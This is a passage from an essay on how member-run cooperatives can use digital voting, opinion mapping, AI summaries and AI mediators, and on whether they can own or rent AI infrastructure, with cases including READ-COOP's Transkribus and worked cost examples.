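Real members don't respond so strongly. One cooperative leader told Mannan and Pek about a system in which members submit resolutions online and software sends the emails, opens the vote and moves each resolution through the later stages. Just under 20% of the cooperative's 1,912 members took part in its latest vote, enough to meet the 10% quorum. At that minimum turnout, fewer than 100 members could pass a resolution for everyone. Inconvenience was evidently not the main obstacle, which fits Bunders's finding that attachment matters and digital skill doesn't.

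The software can also shut people out. Many of the waste pickers on the recycling platform had phones without enough memory for the app. Other cooperatives used blockchain-based voting tools that some of their workers found too complicated. *The rise and fall of DAOstack* (2025) describes the decline of one of these tools. A cooperative that votes through someone else's product needs a copy of its records and another way to vote.

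Short time limits can also keep members from voting. Honeypot's votes closed within 24 hours and needed a 66% majority. A member on the other side of the world could sleep, work a long shift and miss the vote. Keeping votes open for a week would be fairer but would slow decisions.

A proposal's wording can also push people towards one answer. For *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026), researchers recruited 375 people to read proposals from organisations that vote through a blockchain. At least three people checked each proposal and marked, among other things, whether its wording suggested a particular choice. A cooperative could easily do the same by asking three members who didn't help draft a proposal to read it before the vote opens.

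### Mapping the opinions of drivers and riders

A vote needs a finished proposal. Opinion-mapping tools, such as the open-source program Polis, help a group find out what it might agree on before anyone writes one. They work in four steps:

1. Members submit short statements, such as "Fares should rise at night."
2. Other members mark each statement "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can't reply to it, which prevents long arguments between a few people.
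3. The software compares everyone's answers and puts people who answered alike into the same group.
4. It looks for statements with support in every group.

Suppose a taxi cooperative has 60 drivers and 40 riders as members, and the software finds that the two classes answer very differently. Statement X is "Raise all fares by 10% and give drivers the money." Statement Y is "Raise fares only after midnight." The tool can score each one by multiplying the groups' shares:

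score = share of drivers who agree × share of riders who agree

| | Drivers who agree | Riders who agree | All members | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 of 60 (100%) | 0 of 40 (0%) | 60% | 0 |
| Y | 33 of 60 (55%) | 22 of 40 (55%) | 55% | 0.30 |

Majority rule ranks X first because there are more drivers than riders. Multiplying the two groups' levels of support ranks Y first, because a statement that one group rejects completely scores zero, however popular it is with the other. Daemo's rule, which requires a majority in each group, would also reject X and pass Y.

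However, the two methods can give different results. Suppose all 60 drivers and 13 of the riders support statement Z, "Let drivers refuse any trip without a penalty". It scores 1 × 0.325, or about 0.33, which is higher than Y's score, even though two-thirds of riders don't support it. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee agreement across the groups, so members should see each group's share as well as the product.

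The score also depends on how the software divides people into groups. Suppose 40 of the drivers work full-time and 20 part-time, and all 33 drivers who support Y are full-timers. If the software treats part-timers as a third group, Y's score becomes 33/40 × 0/20 × 22/40, which is zero. Y, the most promising compromise, drops from the top of the list even though nobody has changed their mind. Someone had to choose how many groups the software would look for, or accept its default.

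A cooperative may also have good reasons to adopt something that one group rejects. If X were a safety rule for drivers instead of a pay rise, a score of zero would mean only that riders did not want to bear the cost. Opinion mapping is more useful for finding neglected compromises than for deciding what is fair.

The best-known use of Polis was a 2015 public consultation in Taiwan on how to regulate Uber. The government didn't have to act on the points of agreement, and the participants didn't own the companies concerned. Members of a cooperative would be setting their own pay and fares, so they would have more reason to answer tactically, for example by marking "disagree" on every statement that might cost them money.

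### Summaries and AI mediators

Short statements leave out people's reasons, but a language model can work with longer discussions. In Meyer's trial of small online member meetings, AI software transcribes the recordings and a language model summarises them for the board. The system links the summary to the transcripts so that readers can trace its basis.

Mistakes can enter at either stage. Meyer was still working out how well the software handles strong Austrian dialects, and if it garbles a farmer's words, the farmer's point may be missing from the summary. The model may also leave out minority views, a known weakness of AI summaries. Random checks don't reliably catch this. If 10 of 200 comments raise the same minority concern and a member compares 20 random comments with the summary, the chance that none of the 20 mentions it is about one in three. It is safer to send the draft to everyone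 who commented and ask whether it includes their point.

An AI mediator drafts a position for a group to adopt. Many later designs follow the "Habermas Machine", which Google DeepMind researchers described in 2024. Each participant wrote an opinion, and a language model drafted several possible group statements. Another model predicted how each person would rank them, and the system chose the one with the best combined ranking. Participants then criticised that statement, and the first model revised it. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the research, and participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

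This evidence comes from online experiments and a virtual citizens' assembly, not from cooperatives. The participants were recruited to discuss public policy and didn't have to live under the statement they chose. Language models have improved greatly since then, so a mediator built today would probably write better drafts. It is less clear that better drafts would help drivers and riders divide money, since some of them are bound to lose.

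### Can AI counter degeneration?

Meyer's trial directly tests the idea in five large cooperatives in Austria and South Tyrol, each with more than 100 members who are self-employed or run small family businesses. Members mostly just vote at the annual assembly, and the cooperatives struggle to fill board seats. The online meetings were due to start in mid-April 2026, and interviews are planned for January 2027. The essay describing the trial therefore does not report turnout or whether the summaries changed any decisions.

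The argument for expecting a benefit is that boards often don't know what members want, and telling them takes members a lot of effort. A summary of 100 conversations could reduce both problems. It could also reduce the influence of the most powerful members, because the board would have a record of what everyone else thinks.

But a cooperative can also degenerate when its board knows what members want and ignores it. Knowing may even make members easier to ignore, because the board can present a summary as "the view of the members" and see less need for an assembly where they might vote it out. Board members in the cooperatives Meyer studied wanted more participation but had little confidence in what members could contribute. One manager said that members "stop thinking, as soon as they deliver their crops".

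Members may also gain more from meeting one another than from the AI. Bunders found that people with more contacts in a cooperative were more likely to take part, and in small online groups members meet people they would otherwise never speak to. As Meyer describes the trial, all five cooperatives get both the meetings and the summaries, so if participation rises, it will be hard to tell whether the language model contributed. A cooperative could test this by holding ten such meetings, having the model summarize five and a human note-taker summarize the other five, and comparing which points reach the board and what the board does about them.

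Meyer will also survey members before the meetings and six months afterwards about their trust in the board, the management and one another. Trust is worth measuring, but members can trust a board and still leave everything to it. Counting how many speakers had not attended an assembly in the past three years, and how many board decisions changed, would show more about whether members govern. If attendance rises from 20 members to 60 but only five of the 60 are newcomers, the meetings have mainly given active members another place to talk.

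### Who configures the tool

Someone has to set up each of these tools, and that person can influence the result before members see it. Agenda control is an old problem, but it is hard to notice in software because a default setting doesn't look like a decision. Schneider argues in *Governable Spaces* that online communities have a built-in "implicit feudalism", in which the software gives administrators almost unlimited power and gets everyone else used to putting up with it.

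The research collective behind Daemo made decisions by consensus, and its rules counted anyone who didn't respond to a proposal as agreeing. A member who objected but then didn't reply for a week also counted as agreeing. If a disagreement stalled and went to a vote, opponents needed more than half of the votes to block the proposal, so a tie meant that it passed. Under these rules, a proposal with three supporters, four opponents and 43 silent members would pass by consensus if the opponents were too busy with exams to reply for a week. A rule that counted silence as refusal would stop it. Both rules are defensible, and the collective wanted to favour action, but whoever wrote the rule had a large effect on what got done.

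In Meyer's trial, the researcher works out the topics with the management and the board beforehand. This is practical because members are more likely to come if the subject interests them. But if members' main complaint is managers' pay, it may never become a topic, and then even a good summary will leave it out.

Advocates can answer that someone always sets the agenda, and that a chairperson's choices are often harder to trace than a program's. The second point holds if the cooperative publishes the program's settings. Members would need to be able to see, and change by vote, the instructions given to the model, the number of opinion groups, the quorum, the closing time and how silence is treated. They would also need a way to add a topic without the board's permission. Daemo's threshold of a tenth of active members may suit a small cooperative, but in one with 5,000 active members, raising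 a question would take 500 people.

Urrutia Oñate's 2026 report offers a broader framework for cooperatives that use AI in financial decisions. It treats trust as something members build and test through routine work, which it divides into technical, organisational, social and institutional parts. Suppose a cooperative lender uses a model to recommend which members should get loans. The technical part would include testing the model's predictions and checking whether anyone can explain them. The organisational part would be deciding which committee is responsible for the recommendations, and the social part would be teaching members enough to question a refusal. The institutional part would be making sure the arrangement complies with financial regulation.

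The framework takes few extra resources to adopt because existing assemblies and councils would do this work. It also partly answers the worry that members can't govern what they don't understand. But it relies on member participation, which degenerating cooperatives have lost. If only a fifth of members are active, the people who already run everything else will also oversee the AI.

A cooperative could avoid this problem by choosing a small panel by lot to check its tools and paying the panellists, as Daemo planned to pay its jurors $10 an hour. With six new panellists every quarter, each member of a 200-person cooperative would serve about once every eight years. Nobody would serve long enough to become the kind of specialist Michels worried about, though the panel would have to rely on staff or outside experts to explain how the tools work.

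## Whether member-run groups can use AI without depending on large AI companies

A panel of members can find a fault in an AI tool, but the cooperative can fix it only if it controls the tool or can persuade whoever does. In *Building a Solidarity Ecosystem for AI* (2026), Scholz and Mark Esposito argue that democratic AI "cannot simply rent space on the extraction stack". They want workers, communities and public institutions to own every layer of the technology, including the data centres. Hardly any member-run group could afford that, so most have to decide which parts they need to own and which they can safely rent.

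### What an AI tool needs

| | Own | Share | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | A cooperative can buy chips but can't make them | Possible, with other groups or a university | Cheaper for occasional use |
| Data centre | Realistic only with many steady customers | Possible, through a federation or a public institution | The usual choice |
| Model | Realistic if the model is small and specialised | Anyone can download an open-weight model | The only way to use the best closed models |
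| Data | Yes | Yes, if members agree | Rarely necessary |
| Engineers | A cooperative can employ them or admit them as members | Possible, through a federation | A small group may have to hire an outside firm |

No cooperative can avoid large companies completely. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* describes chip production as extremely concentrated and cloud computing as dominated by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But buying chips creates less dependence than renting computing from a cloud company, which can raise its price for the next month.

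Renting server space is still often the sensible choice. Tara Merk favours cooperative data centres, but acknowledges in the Platform Cooperativism Consortium's *The Promise and Perils of Cooperative Data Centers* that small organisations usually find renting much cheaper and easier than buying and maintaining their own servers.

### What renting exposes a group to

Suppose a drivers' cooperative rents a language model to answer passengers' messages for 10 cents a trip. After this and other per-trip expenses, each trip leaves $2 towards fixed costs of $240,000 a year, so the cooperative breaks even at 120,000 trips. If the supplier triples its price, each trip leaves $1.80, and the cooperative needs about 133,000 trips. Its members have no vote on the supplier's price and can only decide whether to pay it, switch suppliers or stop using the model.

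The supplier also decides what customers may do with its model. Its rules on sexual content might prevent a cooperative of sex workers such as Honeypot from using the model to summarise members' discussions. Suppliers also retire old models, so a mutual aid fund that has checked how one model ranks requests for cash would have to repeat the work with its replacement, which might rank the same families differently.

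Access can also end suddenly. The Drivers Cooperative's app went down over unpaid Google services, an ordinary commercial risk. Scholz and Esposito worry more about political pressure, and give the example of the International Criminal Court, which depended on Microsoft while the Trump administration was threatening the court. A network that helps families hide from immigration agents has good reason to share this worry, probably more than a photographers' cooperative does.

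Such a network's records are also a concern, because using a rented model usually means sending the supplier any text the model processes. Volunteers could delete the names first, but a request that mentions a street, three children and a father detained on Tuesday may still identify the family. A contract can forbid the supplier to keep the text or train on it, but members have to trust the supplier to comply, and a court could still order it to hand over anything it has kept.

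A group can limit these risks by keeping its instructions, records and test cases in ordinary files that it can take to another supplier. Many uses involve little risk. A community kitchen can draw up its rota with a simple program on a laptop, and it loses little if it can no longer use a rented model to edit its newsletter. Owning the tool matters much more when it handles records that could put people in danger or decides who gets work.

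### How READ-COOP came to own Transkribus

READ-COOP is the best example of a cooperative that owns its AI. Its service, Transkribus, turns images of historical documents into searchable text. Universities developed it in two EU-funded projects. The first, led from Valencia, received €2.4 million between 2013 and 2015, and the second, led from Innsbruck, received €8.2 million between 2016 and 2019. *The artificial intelligence cooperative* (Terras, Anzinger and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 20,000 people had registered by early 2019. The grant ended that June, so the team had to find another way to pay for the service.

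They founded a cooperative the next day, with 12 signatories. According to Terras and colleagues, no other Austrian university spin-off had taken this form. The cooperative already had working software, an audience and paying customers, including the national archives of the Netherlands and Finland, which had commissioned large jobs during the grant period. Income from such jobs and the first members' shares provided the starting capital, and the University of Innsbruck supplied office space and computing for the first few months. The project team had estimated that recreating the training data alone would cost at least €2 million to €3 million.

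The Drivers Cooperative had none of these advantages when it paid engineers to build an app from nothing.

### Who owns it and who pays

In October 2024 Transkribus had 235,000 registered user accounts. READ-COOP had 227 members according to Terras and colleagues, or 230 according to Tortorici (2026), in *Un'alternativa al capitalismo digitale?*. It had 255 at its 2025 annual meeting, and now advertises more than 250, in over 35 countries, in *A cooperative to unlock our written past*. That is roughly one member for every thousand accounts, although a member university or archive may have many users.

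Individuals pay €250 for a share, which carries one vote, and €62.50 a year after that. Institutions pay €1,000 for each vote and €250 a year, and can have at most five votes however many shares they buy. A national archive can therefore have five times as many votes as an individual historian, which departs from the usual rule of one vote per member. In 2020, 34 of the 55 members (62%) attended the annual meeting or sent a proxy. In 2025, 75 of 255 (29%) did.

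Annual fees pay for very little of the service. About 45% of members in October 2024 were individuals, so the fees would have come to roughly:

(102 × €62.50) + (125 × €250) ≈ €38,000 a year

READ-COOP then had 36 employees, equivalent to about 21 full-time. It pays them mainly by charging users, most of whom aren't members. Since October 2020 users have bought credits to process pages, and since 2024 they have received 100 free credits a month. Members get a discount on credits. The cooperative also sells subscriptions, which include its better models, and takes on large contracts. Even so, staff costs had reached 85% of turnover before the cooperative cut its workforce in early 2024, which brought them down to 70%. Eight of the 34 members who answered a 2023 survey mentioned cost as a drawback.

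READ-COOP owns its models but doesn't publish them. Users can export their transcriptions and training data, but they can't download a model and run it elsewhere. Terras and colleagues argue that publishing the models would let large AI companies copy the work and offer a rival service, which would threaten the cooperative's income. This fear is reasonable, but keeping the models private means that users who avoid depending on a large company depend on READ-COOP instead, though they can at least join and vote. Since 2022, organisations with sensitive documents have also been able to install Transkribus on their own servers.

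READ-COOP has moved off the university's systems and now runs its own computing. Its latest recognition engine adapts TrOCR, a design that Microsoft researchers published. This is a mild form of dependence, because Microsoft can't withdraw a published design.

### Competition from general-purpose models

Transkribus gets about 5% of handwritten characters wrong on average, or 75 on a page of 1,500 characters. If the errors fell at random, 23% of five-letter words would contain at least one (1 − 0.95⁵). This accuracy is good enough for searching a large archive, but a scholar preparing an edition would still have to correct every page.

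The average comes from testing models on material set aside during their training, so a new user may get worse results. Generative History's *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it’s a Bitter Lesson* puts the error rate on English documents at 8% of characters and 20% of words. Users can reduce the character error rate to around 3% by supplying dozens of pages of transcriptions. The article argues that Gemini 3, a general-purpose model from Google, makes such specialised training unnecessary.

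*Unlocking the archives* (Humphries, Leddy and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study co-written by the same newsletter's author, similarly found that large language models were more accurate, faster and cheaper than specialised software. But when Transkribus compared its own model with the language models of the time, the best language model made about three times as many errors as the Transkribus model.

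Each side was testing a method it favoured, and the documents differed. The cooperative used 2,000 pages in 13 languages, chosen to represent what its users upload, while the figures in Generative History are for English, which language models tend to read best. So Transkribus may have kept its lead on, for example, old Dutch court records after losing it on English letters. Google has since released newer models.

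READ-COOP has kept improving its own model. *Introducing Text Titan II* (Stauder) reports 47% fewer character errors than the previous version in the cooperative's own test of 2,016 pages. Competition from general-purpose models clearly concerns its leaders, because the board opened the September 2026 user conference by discussing how to position Transkribus as those models move into its field (Transkribus, 2026).

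In interviews for *Bringing AI back to the community* (Park, 2026), READ-COOP's two executive directors said the cooperative would connect existing language models to Transkribus instead of building large ones itself. Users will have to opt in, because commercial suppliers don't give the same guarantees about data, and the cooperative will tell them what it shares and for how long. If a supplier withdrew, users would lose some extra features but could still transcribe documents with READ-COOP's own models. Other cooperatives could also own the technology they can't do without and rent the rest.

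### A general route or a niche

Terras and colleagues recommend cooperatives for AI tools that began with public grants, though they accept that READ-COOP may be an outlier. After searching for a year, they found no other cooperative that develops and hosts its own AI platform for other people to use. Nearly all of them are members of READ-COOP, and one of the two peer reviewers did not approve their paper. In his slides, Tortorici also asks whether Transkribus is an exception or a niche, and whether it will last.

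The €10.6 million in public grants funded the riskiest stage. It comes to about €47,000 for each member in October 2024, far more than members could have been expected to invest in software that might not work. The field was also unusual, because archives had a need that large companies had largely neglected and the budgets to pay for it. Their staff produced training data as they worked, since each page they corrected could help train a better model. Archives could also wait for a transcription, while taxi passengers need a car quickly.

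READ-COOP therefore looks like a niche that public funding made possible, but there may be others like it. A federation of farming cooperatives with years of labelled photographs of diseased crops could do the same if a government paid for the first model, but a food bank that wants help with its emails would gain nothing from this approach.

### Cooperative data centres

Cooperatives have owned data centres before. GAD eG ran them for German cooperative banks from 1963 to 2015, under the strict rules that apply to banking data. It opened new sites, increased its revenue and took over other firms. In 2015 it merged with Fiducia IT AG, a competitor and joint-stock company, and ceased to exist as a cooperative.

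*Cooperative Data Centers* (Merk, 2026) concludes from this history that such centres can emerge when members save money, share risks, gain legal or financial advantages and trust the cooperative culture around them. Rising costs and a consolidating market can then push the centres away from member ownership. This could happen, for example, if members start to leave. If a centre costs €5 million a year and 500 members share the bill equally, each pays €10,000. If 100 of them find a cheaper supplier, the other 400 must pay €12,500 each, which gives them a reason to leave too.

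GAD's members were banks, which need computing every day and can pay for it. Its 52 years are good evidence that a large group of established cooperatives can run a data centre, but little evidence that a network of delivery riders could. AI also needs expensive chips that quickly become outdated, so a modern centre would have to raise new capital more often.

It is also unclear who would organise one. Scholz and Esposito point out in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the International Cooperative Alliance represents about a billion members, but that its structure suits advocacy better than running shared infrastructure.

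In *Cooperative Interventions in the AI Stack* (2026), a commentary on work by Merk and by Kenzo Soares Seto, Nimmannorrawong treats AI as a set of layers and suggests that cooperatives look for the ones where they can act, together with public institutions and other organisations that share their values. Seto's research on Brazil suggests ways governments could help, such as favouring cooperatives in public purchasing, offering tax incentives and sharing technology. Nimmannorrawong warns that isolated cooperatives may become dependent on suppliers and that companies may absorb successful ones, and calls for funding that doesn't require cooperatives to give up control. The essay gives no cost figures, so it is more a general direction than a plan.

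Sharing a university's computers is a more modest option. In 2024, researchers used a computing cluster in Darmstadt to optimise READ-COOP's text-recognition model, partly with transcriptions from its members, according to HKHLR, which supports high-performance computing at universities in Hesse, Germany. Such help is easier for READ-COOP to get because its members include universities, while a drivers' cooperative would need to find a willing partner.

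### Running an open-weight model

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. A group can download the model, run it on its own machine and train it further on its own examples, within the terms of the licence. The group's copy keeps working even if the developer closes down. However, developers often keep the training data secret, and somebody still has to supply the computing power. A reading list from the Platform Cooperativism Consortium (2026) includes a paper on this problem, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed*.

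How much computing a model needs depends first on whether it fits in a chip's memory:

memory in gigabytes ≈ billions of weights × bytes per weight

A model with 7 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 7 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming graphics card. A model with 300 billion weights takes up about 300 gigabytes and needs at least four data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. Both need some extra memory while running.

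Suppose a group buys a computer that can run an AI model for $3,000 and uses it for three years, which works out to $83 a month. Electricity adds $20, and three hours of maintenance at $50 an hour add $150, for a total of $253 a month. If a commercial supplier charges one cent per request, the group saves money only if it makes more than about 25,300 requests a month. A mutual aid network with 60 requests a week would pay the supplier $2.60 a month, so it could justify the computer only as a way to keep its records private.

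The larger model is too expensive for most groups to run alone. If each of its four chips rents for $3 an hour, running them day and night costs about $8,760 a month. Ten cooperatives could share the model for $876 each. They would still be renting the chips, but they could move the model to another data centre if the price rose.

The best closed models are still ahead overall, though the size of the gap depends on the task. In *Handwriting Recognition Benchmark*, Dilmegani tested models on 100 samples of modern cursive handwriting. The small open model olmOCR-2, with 7 billion weights, finished in the top three alongside GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Those two are no longer the newest closed models, but they are far larger and built for general use. A small model can therefore do very well at one narrow job.

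One task in the University of Basel's RISE benchmark shows a wider gap. Models have to make sense of a printed English newspaper page from the twentieth century. The best closed models scored 96.8, and a version of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 71.2. But a single score is weak evidence, because Claude Sonnet 5.5, a closed model, scored 82.5 in one recent run and 64.4 in another. The Qwen version also has "Flash" in its name, which suggests that it was built for speed and isn't Alibaba's strongest model.

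A group can learn more by testing models on its own work. A mutual aid network could take 50 old requests, remove the names and count how many each model sorts correctly. If the open model gets 47 right and the closed one 49, keeping the records on the network's own computers is probably worth two more errors. If the open model gets only 30 right, coordinators would spend much of their time correcting its mistakes.

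### AI coding and the cost of an app

The Drivers Cooperative spent $600,000 on its app in 2022 alone. One person quoted in Tortorici's slides said the cooperative had spent "millions" in all and called the platform its biggest mistake. AI coding tools could make such a project cheaper, but by less than their speed at writing code suggests, because members benefit only when the software works and reaches their phones.

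Suppose half of the $600,000 pays for writing code and the other half for testing, security, repairs and finding out what drivers need. If AI cuts the cost of writing code by two-thirds, that half falls to $100,000 and the total to $400,000, saving the cooperative a third. Even if writing the code cost nothing, the cooperative would still need $300,000 for everything else, and reviewing large amounts of AI-written code could increase that amount.

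In the earlier break-even example, that saving would change the number of trips the cooperative needs each day:

| | Without AI coding | With AI coding |
|---|---|---|
| Own app | 1,068 | 795 |
| App shared by ten cooperatives | 329 | 301 |

In this example, sharing the app saves far more than AI does. AI tools might help most in a federation such as CoopCycle, where every member cooperative benefits from any time the developers save.

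A cooperative's rivals can use the same AI coding tools. Uber already spreads its engineering costs over so many trips that cheaper code barely lowers the cost of each one, so a small cooperative should save more per trip directly. But Uber can also use the tools to add features that passengers will then expect from every service, and new companies can enter the market more cheaply.

Most AI coding tools run on models rented from large AI companies, but they are among the safer things for a cooperative to rent, because the code they have already written keeps working if the supplier raises its price or withdraws. The cooperative still needs an engineer who understands that code, or it may have to keep paying for the tool to repair its own app.
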